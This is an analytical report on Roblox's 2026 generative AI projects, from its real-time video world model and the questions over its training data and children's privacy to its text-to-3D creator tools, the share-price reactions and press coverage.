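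A new frame appears every 62.5 milliseconds, but the player may wait longer than that for a reaction. Suppose one chip generates a frame in compressed form and a second chip decodes it into pixels, with each step taking 62.5 milliseconds. While the second chip decodes frame 10, the first generates frame 11. The system still produces 16 frames per second, but each frame takes 125 milliseconds to complete. If the player presses a key just after the first chip has started a frame, the reaction can take nearly 190 milliseconds, not counting internet delay.

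The delay grows if the model generates several frames together. At 16 frames a second, a model that packs four frames into one compressed frame, as Wan does, can respond to the controls only four times a second. Even a model that reacted in the next frame could miss Singh's target of about 30 milliseconds, because that frame may be up to 62.5 milliseconds away.

### What Roblox did not disclose

Roblox did not name the hardware or the size of the model, and the frame rate means little without them. A model that reaches 16 frames per second on one gaming card could run in many homes, but one that needs several data-centre chips for each player would be too expensive for widespread use until chips become much cheaper. An ordinary Roblox server can handle many players at once because their own devices draw the pictures. A video world model must generate a separate video stream for everyone steering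 a character, so it costs more to run with each additional player.

Small teams have been more open about this. *DreamForge-World 0.1 Preview* (Ayupov and Markov-Tsoy, 2026), published four months later, describes a real-time controllable world model adapted from LongLive and the small Wan 2.1 model underneath it, with a separate pathway added for the player's actions. These details show roughly how large the model is, where its picture quality comes from and which weaknesses it may have inherited. The Roblox post doesn't give enough detail to work out any of this for Roblox's model.

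Roblox also gave no session length, and a short clip may end before any drift becomes visible. It didn't publish the delay between a key press and its effect, or between a typed prompt and the change on screen. Viewers can't measure either delay from a recording because they don't see when the player pressed the key, and an editor can cut out a wait or speed up slow footage. There is no evidence that Roblox did so, but the company's own statement is the only support for its claim of real-time operation.

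Roblox also did not say how many seconds of earlier video the model could use. No one described a test in which the player left the boat, walked round a house and returned to see whether the boat was still there.

Finally, Roblox did not disclose how often the model failed. A company chooses which recordings to publish, and this matters a great deal with a model that produces a different result each time. Suppose the model drew a usable boat in only one attempt out of ten. The chance that 30 attempts would include at least one good recording is

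1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

At that rate, the team would almost certainly get its clip, but a player at home would be disappointed nine times out of ten. The real rate may have been far better, but the two videos give no way to estimate it.

Two months later, Roblox (2026) listed areas where world models that work without a game engine fail, including coherence during a session, memory across sessions, latency (the delay before the world reacts) and fine-grained control for creators. Roblox had given no figures for most of these in February. The list was about such models in general, and Roblox didn't tie it to the one in the clips, but its engineers had presumably met these problems in their own work.

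### Dream Theater

The post on X also described what Roblox wanted to do with the model. One idea was "Dream Theater", in which one person "is dreaming, while others watch and prompt them". The dreamer would control the character, and the audience would type prompts for events like the tsunami.

This use suits a video model better than an ordinary multiplayer game would. In a normal Roblox experience, two players who look at the same boat from opposite sides need two different pictures that agree on where the boat is. Dream Theater has only one camera, so the model generates one stream, and Roblox could send copies of it to the audience as a video site does with a live broadcast. Thousands of people could take part without the model having to keep two views consistent. The audience would share a video and a text box, and only the dreamer would walk around. RoboHorizon's *Roblox Unveils AI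 That Can Dream Up Playable Worlds in Real Time* (2026) overlooks this when it presents Dream Theater as a step towards "persistent, and multiplayer digital realities".

Such a theatre would still need rules for choosing which prompts to follow when a hundred people type at once, and a prompt filter, since many Roblox users are young children. The parts of the announcement quoted in the press did not cover the rules or the filter.

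Baszucki described an even more solitary version on No Priors: "a single person by themselves dreaming what they want to dream", with computer-controlled characters as the only company. He placed this at the opposite end of a scale from Roblox as a place to meet friends, and thought that products could appear anywhere between the two. He compared the solitary version to scrolling through short videos in bed at two in the morning, when the app reacts to what the viewer lingers on, and to the film *Vanilla Sky*, whose hero lives for years in an invented world without knowing it.

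### From a dreamed world to a Roblox place

The other planned use matters more to creators. In Roblox's description, quoted by Kotaku, a creator in Roblox Studio would walk around in the generated video and use prompts to "paint" a world. The creator would then convert the result into a 3D representation, or directly into "Roblox native" form, so that many people could play in it at once.

Baszucki described a similar process on the podcast. A creator might ask for a Western world, walk left and right, and request a few horses. Roblox would turn this walk into a rough 3D skeleton. If the creator liked it, further rounds of work would turn the skeleton into a working game. Creators would use the video model only for sketching, and players would never see its output. That would make several of the model's weaknesses tolerable, since a sketch can be blurry and needs to stay consistent for only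 a few minutes.

Roblox did not explain how the conversion, the hardest part of the plan, would work. A native Roblox world is a record of objects, while the video contains only coloured pixels. In Sergey Makeev's August 2026 graphics talk, the demonstration scene that Roblox presented as typical contained about 172,000 data model entries and 59.4 million triangles.

A converter would first have to work out the shapes in the Viking village. When a camera moves, nearby things shift across the picture more than distant ones, and software can use the difference to calculate how far away they are. This works well with film of a real village because the houses stay the same between frames. But a video model may change the slope of a roof while the player walks past, and then no single shape fits all the views.

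The converter would also have to generate the sides of the houses that were never on camera, and determine where one object ends and the next begins. The boat would need a hull that floats, somewhere to sit and a script that lets players climb in. The tsunami is even harder to convert because in the video it is just a moving pattern that looks like water. In a shared game, it would need a position at every moment and a rule for what it does to a house, a boat and each player.

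The 4D generation tool that Roblox had just released could make a car in five parts or an object in a single piece. Turning a whole video into a game would require far more.

On the podcast, Baszucki said it was "still early" both for painting worlds this way and for dreaming as entertainment. He also left open how a world with 10,000 players should store what they share. It might use the compressed video such models work on, a more conventional 3D format, or some mixture nobody had yet discovered. For the near future, he expected a combination of several systems, with one keeping players synchronized and others improving the picture. Roblox announced a design of that kind in April.

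### A research project in the headlines

Peters gives the best independent account of the February demonstration, but saw only a recording. "I couldn't try real-time dreaming myself", Peters wrote, and so could not vouch for how well it worked. Peters had found the worlds from Project Genie poor, and doubted that typed changes would make such worlds much more enjoyable. Karun Channa, a senior director of product at Roblox, told The Verge that the work was still in a "research stage" and had no release timeline.

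The recordings are good evidence that Roblox had a model that could produce these pictures and continue a scene after a new prompt, but much weaker evidence that it did so reliably, at the stated speed, for as long as a person might want to play.

Several outlets nevertheless described real-time dreaming as a tool people could use. eTeknix wrote that it "allows players to generate interactive 3D objects, environments, and more", which confuses it with 4D generation. Goswami called the cave a "playable 3D scene", though it was video. Crichton-Stuart (2026) wrote in *Roblox AI World Model Accused of Copying Expedition 33* that creators could generate environments and immediately explore and share them on Roblox, presenting the planned conversion as an existing feature.

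RoboHorizon confused the dreaming model with two other Roblox technologies. It attributed the model to Cube, which generates 3D objects, and cited a demonstration in which a single prompt turned the old, blocky Roblox map Crossroads into a detailed fantasy world as proof of the model's power. That demonstration used 3D upsampling, which Baszucki explained on No Priors. Upsampling takes a place that a creator has already built and replaces its simple objects with more detailed ones, whereas the dreaming model starts with only text or an image.

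Roblox is partly to blame for the confusion. It put the dreaming clips in a reply to a product launch, and within a few sentences its post went from describing what the model was doing to describing what the company "will" and "could" do with it. It also mentioned "immediate uses" for a model that had no release date.

Other reporters distinguished more carefully between what Roblox had launched and what it had promised. Maldonado (2026) used the headline *Roblox launches new AI game creation tools and promises full scene generation*, and CIO Insider (2026) wrote of "plans" to convert simple prompts into complete 3D environments. Roblox's own newsroom post had said that its technology would "eventually" let any creator generate full scenes from text.

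On launch day, creators could turn on 4D generation in an experience and let players type a request for a car, but Roblox did not release the dreaming model outside the company.

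## February 2026: investors, players and the training data

Investors were already nervous about AI world models when Roblox published its clips. On 29 January 2026 Google had opened Project Genie, a web app built on Genie 3, to adult AI Ultra subscribers in the United States. Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) explained in *Project Genie* that users could describe a world or upload a picture, choose a character and viewpoint, and then walk, ride, fly or drive through the result for up to 60 seconds. They warned that a world might not follow the prompt or the laws of physics, and that characters sometimes responded late to the controls.

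### The fall in game shares

The next day, a Friday, shares in game companies fell sharply. Roblox was down more than 12 percent in afternoon trading, the game-engine maker Unity 21 percent, and the *Grand Theft Auto* publisher Take-Two 10 percent, Kachwala (2026) reported for Reuters in *Videogame stocks slide on Google’s AI model*. At the close, Roblox had lost about 13.2 percent, Unity 24.2 percent and Take-Two 7.9 percent, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Google's Project Genie sparks fall in gaming shares*. A figure of 35 percent for Unity also circulated, from Video Games Chronicle's *Numerous video game company share prices dropped*, but the prices in that article, $38.40 the day before and $27.80 at the lowest point, amount to a fall of 28 percent.

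Investors feared that a model like Genie could replace much of the work of making a game. Some big titles take five to seven years and hundreds of millions of dollars to make, according to Kachwala. If a model could produce a playable world from a sentence, studios might not need an engine, and small rivals could make games that only large companies can afford today. The size of the losses roughly fits this explanation. Unity, which sells an engine, fell most, and Take-Two, which owns famous games, fell least. Roblox, which has its own engine but also a huge community of players and creators, fell by an amount in between.

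Several analysts thought investors had overreacted. Dylan Becker of William Blair called the concerns "overblown", and Robert Coolbrith of Evercore ISI thought investors were ignoring creativity and network effects, Video Games Chronicle reported. A network effect makes a service more valuable as more people join it, so a child whose friends all play on Roblox has a reason to be there even if another service offers a prettier world. Piotr Poniatowski of mBank went further, predicting that the biggest studios would gain most from such tools (*AI Hype Hits Gaming Stocks, But Experts Say Risk Overstated*, ChannelNews).

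Unity's chief executive, Matthew Bromberg, argued that the output of world models is too unpredictable for games that must work the same way every time. He said Unity would use the video as raw material for ordinary engine scenes. Take-Two's president, Karl Slatoff, said Genie was closer to interactive video than to a game engine, according to Outlook Respawn. Both men had shareholders to reassure, but tests showing that video models lose track of objects support their technical argument.

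However, most of these arguments were about Genie as it stood in January, while share prices depend on what investors expect over many years. The 60-second limit would do little to reassure an investor who expected it to be gone in two years. Sherwood News (2026) reported that game shares were still falling sharply weeks later, though Genie was not the only cause. New AI products were also causing losses in business software, financial data and trucking shares, and expensive memory chips were hurting console makers.

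### Baszucki's answer

Roblox held its earnings call on 5 February, after the stock market closed. Two of the eight analysts who asked questions brought up the threat from AI. Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo asked about Genie, and Matthew Cost of Morgan Stanley asked what protected Roblox from disruption by other companies' AI.

David Baszucki, the chief executive, replied to Gawrelski that much current work on world models was "operating in video latent space", meaning that it generated compressed video. Roblox, he said, was instead building a synchronised 3D world for many people.

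Baszucki told Cost that world models were interesting, but "not initially in many of the ways that I think many people think". His example of a good early use was "walking around and painting a world", the sketching tool for creators that Roblox had described on X. He also hoped to connect the model to Moments, Roblox's feed of short gameplay clips. The core of the company's technology would remain "the very difficult problem of 3D cloud synchronization", according to the transcript from S&P Global Market Intelligence. He expected games to disrupt the rest of entertainment by expanding into it, rather than be disrupted themselves.

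He mentioned in passing that Roblox had shown its world model on X "yesterday", which dates the post with the cave clip to 4 February, California time.

His distinction holds up well for multiplayer games. Suppose two players push the same crate from opposite sides at once. A Roblox server receives both pushes, calculates one result and sends it to both players. Two separate video models would each generate their own result, and each player might see the crate slide toward the other. The models would need some shared record of the crate's position to produce the same result. Google itself had listed several characters acting independently in one world as an unsolved problem for Genie 3, so the January product was no substitute for playing with friends on Roblox.

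But the same objection applied to Roblox's own model. Real-time dreaming also produced video, and the published clips showed one character at a time. The clips did not add to Roblox's advantage in multiplayer games, which came from its existing engine and servers.

The answer was weaker on rivals that people use alone. Someone who spends an evening alone in a generated world is not on Roblox that evening, and Baszucki himself described solitary dreaming as a possible product in the No Priors interview released the same day. The network effects that Coolbrith pointed to protect time that depends on friends much better than time people would happily spend alone. To judge the risk, investors would need to know how much of the time spent on Roblox is of each kind, but Baszucki gave no such figure.

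His case also depended on the state of research in early 2026. If researchers learn to keep several players' video streams consistent, multiplayer will no longer separate the two technologies so clearly. Baszucki seemed to expect the two to merge somewhat, because he told Gawrelski that Roblox was optimistic about "hybridizing" different AI components.

### Why the shares rose

The quarter's results explain the jump in Roblox's shares that evening much better than the dreaming clips do. Bookings, the money players spend in a period, had grown 63 percent to $2.22 billion, while analysts had expected $2.05 billion. Roblox counts most of this money as revenue only later, spread over the 27 months that an average paying user stays. For 2026, Roblox forecast bookings of $8.28 billion to $8.55 billion. Analysts had expected $7.87 billion, $410 million less than the bottom of that range, according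 to Kachwala (2026), in *Roblox forecasts strong annual bookings as gaming platform momentum grows; shares jump*.

Kachwala reported that the shares rose around 23 percent in extended trading. According to Asianet Newsable, the gain peaked at 27 percent and settled at 7.4 percent. The next morning the shares were up 8.5 percent at $65.71, as Orozco (2026) reported in *Roblox Stock Bounces Off Q4 Losses with Key User Metrics*. Seven brokerages still cut their price targets.

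The clips had been public for about a day when the results came out, and the stock was still down more than 25 percent for the year. Investors heard the results and Baszucki's remarks on AI within the same few hours, so nobody can separate their effects exactly. The forecast was far enough above expectations that it would have lifted the price even without the world model.

### A familiar-looking cave

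Players paid more attention to the woman in the glowing cave. Many saw her as Maelle, a main character in *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, with the same hairstyle and clothes, and the cave as Flying Waters, an underwater-looking area of the game. One user asked, "Why did it make Expedition 33?" in a widely shared post quoted by GamesRadar+. Another asked Sandfall Interactive, the game's developer, what it thought of the clip, and wondered what Roblox had trained its model on.

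Kotaku wrote that the prompt had "unmistakably used footage" of the game and accused the model of plagiarism. Google had faced similar complaints the week before, when Project Genie produced worlds that looked like Nintendo's Mario and Zelda games.

The resemblance is evidence that the model was trained on footage of the game, but how strong it is depends on whether the clip was made from the text prompt alone. The published prompt, "woman in a glowing cave", didn't mention the game, a hairstyle or a costume. If the model had only those words, it must have learned the details elsewhere, most likely from footage of the game. Trailers, reviews and recorded playthroughs of a popular game are easy to find online. Chance is an unlikely explanation when both the character and the setting match the same game, although viewers picked this scene out of several and said less about the ones that didn't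 remind them of anything.

But Roblox's model could also start from an image. In Project Genie, a separate image model, Nano Banana Pro, draws a preview from the user's text prompt, and Genie 3 turns it into a moving world. If Roblox used an image generator in the same way, Maelle's clothes could have come from that generator's training data, even if the video model was never trained on the game. If someone at Roblox supplied a picture from the game, the clip would not be evidence about the training data. The text prompt on the clip makes a supplied picture less likely.

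The likeness could also have come from an existing video model, if Roblox adapted one. Roblox might not know which videos that model was trained on. Knowing when the footage was collected would help, because a collection finished before the game's release in 2025 could contain little of the game beyond trailers.

Even proof that the model had trained on the game would not show whether Roblox had permission, since the model could produce the same cave from licensed footage or from footage taken without asking. Whether the clip infringed copyright is a separate question, and the answer would depend on how much of the game's protected design the clip reproduced and on what the law allows companies to do with training material.

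Roblox could have answered most of the technical questions itself. Its engineers could run the prompt a hundred times without a starting image to see how often Maelle appears, and they could search the training videos for the game. Roblox has not published results from either check. In the days after the clip appeared, Kotaku found no official statement from Sandfall, and eTeknix reported that players who asked the studio about permission had received no response. Crichton-Stuart noted that Roblox had not said whether copyrighted material from outside the company influenced the output.

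### What Roblox said about its data

Roblox said on X that it trained the model on "a combination of data, including proprietary Roblox 3D avatar/world interaction data". In a message quoted by GamesRadar+, Baszucki described the sources as "internal Roblox data, as well as open source video data".

Roblox can use its internal data to train a model to respond to controls. Ordinary online video shows a character turning left but rarely records which key the player pressed. Roblox's servers handle every character's movements, so the company can match what players did with what happened next, and its engine can draw the scene again as video for the model to train on.

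Roblox gameplay is a less convincing source for the look of the clips, because most Roblox games have simple, blocky or cartoonish graphics, while the model drew a fairly realistic woman in an elaborate costume. That look probably came mainly from the outside video, which Roblox has said very little about. "Open source" normally means that the owner has licensed something for anyone to use. People in AI also use the phrase loosely for any collection that researchers can download, and some of these are only lists of links to online videos whose makers still own the copyright. Baszucki didn't name a collection or say which meaning he intended.

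About a week after Roblox announced Roblox Reality on 29 April, its engineering chief, Anupam Singh, described the training data more broadly. He said in an interview for GamesBeat's *Roblox wants its upcoming Roblox Reality product to balance generative AI* that the video model was trained on "various open source video models" and on "internet-scale video data". Engineers don't usually train a model "on" other models, so Singh may have meant that Roblox started from one of these models and trained it further, or that it trained its own model to imitate their output, as Self Forcing does with Wan. In both cases, the new model inherits patterns from videos that somebody else chose.

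Video collected at internet scale would almost certainly include a lot of recorded gameplay. But Singh was talking about the model for Roblox Reality, and Roblox has not said whether the February model used the same material.

### Thirteen billion hours

Roblox gave several figures for the size of its data, and they don't quite agree. Baszucki spoke of 13 billion hours a month, but Roblox wrote 12 billion in its shareholder letter, published the same day as the call. Baszucki also told investors that Roblox captured "roughly 30,000 years of human interaction data" every day.

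The letter also reported how long people used Roblox in the fourth quarter of 2025, which was 35 billion hours. Dividing by three gives the monthly average:

35 billion ÷ 3 ≈ 11.7 billion hours a month

The quarter had 92 days and a year has 8,760 hours, so the same total can be turned into years per day:

35 billion ÷ 92 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 43,000 years a day

| Figure | Billion hours a month | Years a day |
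|---|---|---|
| Baszucki, monthly hours | 13 | 48,000 |
| Shareholder letter, monthly hours | 12 | 45,000 |
| Reported use, fourth quarter of 2025 | 11.7 | 43,000 |
| Baszucki, data captured daily | 8.1 | 30,000 |

The 12 billion is the reported figure rounded up. The 13 billion may date from the third quarter, when Roblox had more daily users. The 30,000 years is about 30 percent lower than actual use, perhaps because the number is old or because Roblox records only part of what people do. All of these figures have the right order of magnitude, and few other companies could match them.

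These hours measure how long people played, not how much of that play was used to train the model. The total counts every person separately, so ten friends who spend an hour in the same game add ten hours, even though they share one world. Much of the play is also repetitive, such as waiting for plants to grow, and a model gains little from more recordings of it.

Using all of it would be impractical anyway. If a chip could process video 100 times faster than people play it, a single pass over one month's 13 billion hours would take 130 million hours of chip time, or about 178,000 chips running nonstop for a month. A model can be trained on much less. Lucid's imitation of *Minecraft* used 200 hours. Roblox has not published how many hours it used to train the February model, or what share came from its own games.

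### Children, creators and consent

Baszucki told investors that Roblox captured its interaction data in a "PII and privacy compliant way". PII is personally identifiable information, such as a name or an address. The assurance matters because most users whose age Roblox had checked were under 18.

Roblox's privacy policy sets out what the company may do with personal data (Roblox, 2026). This version took effect on 30 April 2026, almost three months after the clips. The company's summary of changes mentions only advertising and sharing information with authorities, so the passages on training were probably similar in February.

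For children under 13, the policy lets Roblox use persistent identifiers, such as IP addresses and device IDs, only for listed internal purposes, including security, logging in and personalising content. AI training is not on the list. But the rule doesn't cover gameplay itself, and a record that a character walked to a boat and climbed in would probably not count as personal information under the policy if nothing linked it to a child. Roblox could therefore train on such records of children's play without breaking this rule, but it has not said whether it does.

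The shareholder letter listed avatar movement, facial expression, chat and voice among the data Roblox had for training its AI models, but didn't link all of them to the dreaming model. According to the policy, the player's own device converts camera video into facial animation and doesn't send the video to Roblox, so the company presumably records expressions only as animation. Roblox also promises not to store the physical movements of people who play in virtual reality. It may use voice recordings from users aged 13 and over for training where the law permits, but in the European Economic Area and Brazil it needs the user's consent.

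The policy is vaguer about what people write. It says Roblox may use posted content "for training or to help us to improve the way we filter content". Read alone, "training" could cover any AI model, but the section for European users is narrower and gives training the filters as its example. The policy is even vaguer about game data. Roblox says it may collect information about the state of a game to catch rule-breakers, and elsewhere reserves a general right to use personal data to improve its service and "research relevant technologies". That right could cover a world model, though a parent reading the policy would be unlikely to think of one.

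Creators face a different question, because their buildings, characters and scripts are their own work. *Can you use UGC Characters in your game in 2025?* (2025), a thread on Roblox's developer forum, quotes a clause from the company's terms at that time that gives Roblox a permanent, royalty-free licence to use content for purposes including "the training, development, and use of machine learning and related models", with no duty to pay anyone. The clause also gives rights to the creator of the game in which the content appears, and the text that follows it deals with avatars, so it may not have covered whole games. In an earlier interview with Big Technology, Baszucki described Roblox's hundreds of medieval castles and thousands of cars and dragons as training data for its 3D model, and spoke of using data in a way that complied with copyright and the terms of service.

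Roblox (2026) revised those terms on 30 April and said the new version clarified the use of AI tools and their data. Only people who accept the terms may use the platform. A parent or guardian must read and accept them for a minor, and a parent who lets a child play becomes bound by them. Roblox can therefore cite a contract, but it is weak evidence that a family knowingly agreed to AI training, since the parent's only alternative is to keep the child off Roblox.

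These terms also bind only Roblox users, so the company can't rely on them for permission to train on videos from the rest of the internet, including any footage of *Clair Obscur*.

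## What creators can build from text, 2025 and 2026

While real-time dreaming remained a research project, Roblox released a series of tools that turn text into objects and code inside its game engine. The first, released in March 2025, made single objects. By November 2026, creators could generate and edit whole scenes.

### Cube: a crate in 512 numbers

When Roblox (2025) launched its Cube 3D model, creators could generate objects while building in Roblox Studio, and games could let players generate them during play. The company also published a version for anyone to use outside Roblox. In one example from Roblox's *[Beta] Cube 3D Generation Tools and APIs for Creators*, a player types "brown leather moto jacket" and the jacket appears in the game. People made more than a million objects in the first few months, according to Roblox's *[Beta] Cube 3D Model Updates*.

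Cube outputs a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. *Cube* (2025), a paper by Roblox's Foundation AI team, explains how the model generates one. The team wanted to represent shapes as tokens, the units that language models process and generate, so that a single model could eventually work with both shapes and text.

To turn a crate into tokens, the program picks 8,192 points on its surface. A transformer condenses them into 512 short lists of numbers, and the program replaces each list with a matching entry from a fixed codebook of 16,384 entries. The crate is now a sequence of 512 entry numbers. Because 16,384 is 2¹⁴, each entry number takes 14 bits to store:

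512 × 14 = 7,168 bits = 896 bytes

That is about as much data as a paragraph of plain text. A decoder network turns the tokens back into a shape by estimating whether any given point in space lies inside the crate. Standard software then finds the boundary between inside and outside, covers it with triangles, reduces their number and deletes stray fragments.

The codebook makes training harder. A small adjustment to the network usually leaves the chosen entry unchanged and occasionally switches it to another, so it is hard to tell which adjustments help. To get around this, the team bypassed the codebook half the time during training. They also trained the network to give similar shapes similar numbers. Without this step, the numbers for a car were closer to those for an ice cream than to those for a similar car.

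To generate a shape from text, another transformer predicts the tokens one at a time:

p(t₁, t₂, …, t₅₁₂ | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | t₁, prompt) × …

Frame-by-frame video models use the same rule of probability. But Cube stops after 512 tokens and the engine stores the result, so the crate can't drift while people play with it.

The team trained Cube on about 1.5 million objects from licensed and public collections, plus free models from Roblox's Creator Store that were opted in for training. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the captions from pictures of each object. Roblox has given far less detail about the video used to train its dreaming model.

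The paper's evaluation tested how well the tokens preserve a shape. The team converted toys that the model had never seen into tokens and back, then compared the two versions:

score = volume inside both shapes ÷ volume inside either shape

If a crate measuring 10 units each way came back 11 units tall, the score would be 1,000 ÷ 1,100, or about 91 percent. Cube scored 94.5 percent, and 91.7 percent when the team looked only at points near the surface, where errors show most. CraftsMan, an earlier method, scored 83.6 and 68.8 percent, but it trained on only 170,000 objects, so some of Cube's lead may come from more data. A second version of Cube, trained on the same objects without the codebook, is a fairer comparison. It scored 95.4 and 94.8 percent, so using tokens lowered accuracy near the surface by about three points.

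None of this measures how well Cube follows a prompt. For text-to-shape generation, the team published only selected examples and described their visual quality as "approaching" that of rival models such as Trellis and Hunyuan3D-2.

The paper also describes a prototype that builds whole scenes. A user types "Make a campsite", and a language model writes a list of objects with a description, position, direction and size for each one. Cube then makes the objects. Language models are good at choosing objects, such as tents for a campsite, but worse at placing them, so the team supplied examples of finished layouts, and users could fix mistakes by typing or by moving objects themselves. Objects could turn only around a vertical axis, so the prototype could not lean a ladder against a wall, for example.

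### A red sports car

Cube originally generated each object as a single mesh, so a car's wheels were part of the same surface as its doors. 4D generation, which Roblox opened to all creators in February 2026 after a limited trial, splits an object into parts and adds behaviour.

Suppose a player types "a red sports car" in a racing game whose creator has switched the tool on. The creator's code specifies Car-5, one of two schemas available at launch. A schema lists the parts an object must have, and Car-5 requires a body and four wheels. The model generates a separate mesh for each part, so a script can turn a wheel without turning the car.

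The program then has to fit the scripts to this car. A wheel with a radius of 1 unit rolls about 6.3 units per turn and one twice as large rolls about 12.6, so at the same road speed the larger wheel must spin half as fast or it will appear to skid. The scripts also need the position of each wheel. Roblox includes a step that adapts them to the dimensions of the generated object, though it hasn't published the details.

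The behaviour therefore comes mainly from existing scripts, and the creator of the racing game can write different ones. A language model can suggest settings based on the prompt, such as a higher top speed for a sports car than for a milk van.

The car takes 20 to 40 seconds to generate, according to Roblox's *[Beta] 4D Generation* (2026), and everyone on the same server can then see and use it. In the February beta, it disappeared when the session ended, but Roblox planned to let creators save such objects and bring them back later. Roblox limited each game to 10 requests a minute at first, with a higher limit for games with more players.

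The other launch schema, Body-1, produces any object as a single mesh. With Body-1, the sports car could slide along the road, but its wheels would not turn. GamesBeat gave the example of a generated shovel that a player can pick up and dig with. Under the February schemas, the shovel would be a single mesh, and the game's creator would have to script the digging.

PCGamesN was unimpressed, and its headline said the tool looked "about as good as you'd expect".

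### Wish Master

Roblox's main evidence that players like 4D generation comes from Wish Master, a game in which players wish for things and the game makes them. During its developer Laksh's early access to the tool, players generated more than 160,000 objects, including cars, planes and flying dragons. Because the tool had only two schemas at launch, the planes and dragons were probably single meshes that scripts moved as a whole.

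Laksh also said that play time rose by an average of 64 percent among players who used 4D generation. GamesBeat's *Roblox creators’ favorite new tools and features in 2026* (2026) repeated the figure as a sign of the tool's "massive impact", but the figure doesn't show that the tool caused the increase.

People who like a game are more likely to try its new features. Suppose Wish Master's enthusiasts played for 41 minutes a day and its casual players for 25. If only enthusiasts tried 4D generation, the tool's users would play 64 percent longer than everyone else (41 ÷ 25 = 1.64) even if the tool had no effect.

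Neither account explains what the increase was measured against, so Laksh may instead have compared the same players before and after they started using the tool. That comparison would be better, but players often try a new feature just as their interest in a game is growing. The increase may also shrink as the novelty fades. Some of the extra time may be spent waiting, since ten objects take between three and seven minutes to generate at 20 to 40 seconds each.

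A randomised experiment would settle the question. Laksh could switch the tool on for a random half of Wish Master's players and compare the two halves, including players who had the tool but ignored it. The groups would need separate servers so that players without the tool couldn't drive cars made with it. The test should run for several weeks to let the novelty wear off. Even a clear result would apply mainly to Wish Master, which is built around making wishes, and might not apply to a football game.

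### Letting creators name the parts

Two schemas cover very little of what games need. One racing game may need cars with doors that open, while another needs a bonnet that lifts to show the engine. Roblox therefore planned open schemas, in which creators list whatever parts they like. Its examples included an oven with a door, a handle, knobs and burners.

*CubePart* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Roblox model that takes a creator's text description, such as "a jellyfish-themed race car", and a list of part names. It returns one mesh for each name, and the meshes fit together into a whole object.

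In the first of two stages, a diffusion network with 1.9 billion parameters starts from noise and generates the compressed form of the complete car. It receives the parts list as well as the description, because a car designed without the list might lack a part the creator needs. At first, the network left out some parts and exaggerated others even when the prompt mentioned them. Zhu and colleagues fixed this by training it further on objects whose captions listed their parts.

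Another network, which starts with the trained weights of the first, then generates all the parts together. It uses information about the other parts and the whole car to generate each part, so the wheel and the arch above it can fit together. The connections added to share this information have no effect at the start of training, which preserves what the first network learned about shapes. This stage also works on an existing mesh, so a creator could split up a car made elsewhere.

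The method needs a large collection of objects with named parts. Zhu and colleagues used AI models that understand pictures to label about 2 million parts in 462,000 objects, more than 11 times as many objects as in the largest comparable collection.

CubePart also departs from Roblox's 2025 design by generating parts with diffusion on continuous numbers instead of predicting tokens from a codebook. The 2025 paper found that continuous numbers preserve shapes slightly better, but its team preferred tokens because they wanted a single model for shapes, text and code.

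A named part still needs a script to make it work, such as one that swings an oven door around its hinge or turns a knob. Roblox's *Creator Roadmap 2026* (2026) scheduled custom schemas and a library of ready-made behaviours for different object types for the middle of the year.

### Procedural Models

A mesh from Cube has a fixed shape. If a creator stretches a generated ladder to twice its height, the gaps between the rungs double too. Procedural Models, which Roblox opened for testing in Studio on 28 April 2026, solve this by storing instructions for building the ladder.

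Roblox's *[Studio Beta] Introducing Procedural Models* (2026) includes the script for such a ladder. The number of rungs is

rungs = (height − rung thickness) ÷ spacing, rounded down, + 1

A ladder 11 units tall gets 6 rungs if each rung is 1 unit thick and the spacing is 2. If the creator drags the ladder to 21 units, the script runs again and builds 11 rungs at the same spacing.

Creators can write these scripts themselves or describe the object to Roblox's AI Assistant in text or with a picture. One of Roblox's sample prompts is for a cyberpunk dining table that gains chairs as it gets longer. The AI writes the script once, and the script then runs as ordinary code, so the creator can change the table repeatedly without having the AI generate it again. The objects are made of simple building blocks, so they are easy to edit, but the method is less suitable for something like a face.

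The script rebuilds the object whenever a setting changes, which erases any edits the creator made by hand. To keep those edits, the creator has to disconnect the script and turn the result into an ordinary model.

Roblox made the beta available to all creators, and their response was much warmer than in February. The forum post announcing 4D generation had 63 likes, while a reply from an artist who accused such tools of stealing from artists had 281. The Procedural Models post had 268 likes, and most of the popular replies were enthusiastic. One creator still feared the end of work for 3D modellers, but others answered that people could write the scripts without AI. The difference suggests that many creators object less to automation when they can read and change what it produces, although forum users aren't a representative sample.

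### Build and Scene Generation

All these tools are for people who are already making a game. With Build, a tab in the Roblox phone app that Roblox (2026) announced in July, a user can start one by typing a request, such as a cosy adventure in a dense forest. The user gets a basic game to test, change and share. Several AI models, some from Roblox and some open-source, produce the rules, surroundings, characters and sound. Build shares its back end with Studio, so a creator can start on a phone and continue on a computer.

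Public testing began in New Zealand on 28 July for users aged 9 and over whose age Roblox had checked. The basic version was free, and Roblox planned to charge for extra features and expand to more regions over the following months. It also announced AI agents that would look for bugs, answer questions about a game's statistics and suggest experiments to increase engagement. The agents that suggest experiments could propose the kind of test that the Wish Master figure lacks.

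Many people worried that Build would flood Roblox with bad games. GamesBeat's *Roblox Build enables creators to build one-shot mobile games with AI* asked in its headline whether the tool would "go beyond slop". Roblox answered that it ranks games by how well they keep their players, so poor ones would not reach the home page. The Next Web drew a comparison with Apple's App Store, where AI-made apps had contributed to an 84 percent jump in submissions and Apple had begun to crack down on low-quality ones. Ranking should protect people who choose games from the home page, but it does less for small creators with good new games. Roblox can't measure whether a game keeps players until some have tried it, and these creators have to compete with thousands of generated games for their first players.

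Build could produce a game's surroundings, but in July Roblox said a model that makes entire scenes from one prompt was still "coming soon". That tool reached creators in November. Igromania's *Создавать игры в Roblox станет проще с ИИ-инструментами* (2026), a Russian news report, described a beta of Scene Generation in Studio. It creates a location with models, textures and terrain from text or a picture, usually in two to three minutes. Creators can edit the result, and can also generate rooms, buildings and open areas separately and join them into one world.

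Scene Generation does much of what Roblox had wanted from dreaming as a creator tool. It produces an editable place directly, without the difficult conversion from video to objects, but creators cannot walk through an idea before building it.

Takahashi (2026) reported in *Roblox says more than 80% of its top 100 games used AI* that developers of more than 80 percent of Roblox's top 100 games by hours played used AI in October to speed up creation. In February, one forum user had predicted that almost nobody except makers of low-effort games would put 4D generation in a published game. The October figure doesn't test that prediction, because a studio that used AI to fix one script may count the same as one that let its players generate cars.

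### Checking prompts and results

Roblox filters the prompts and objects in 4D generation for rule violations. It also checks prompts for prohibited brands and other protected names, and rights holders can ask it to remove copies. The tool makes weapons only in games rated for at least mild violence.

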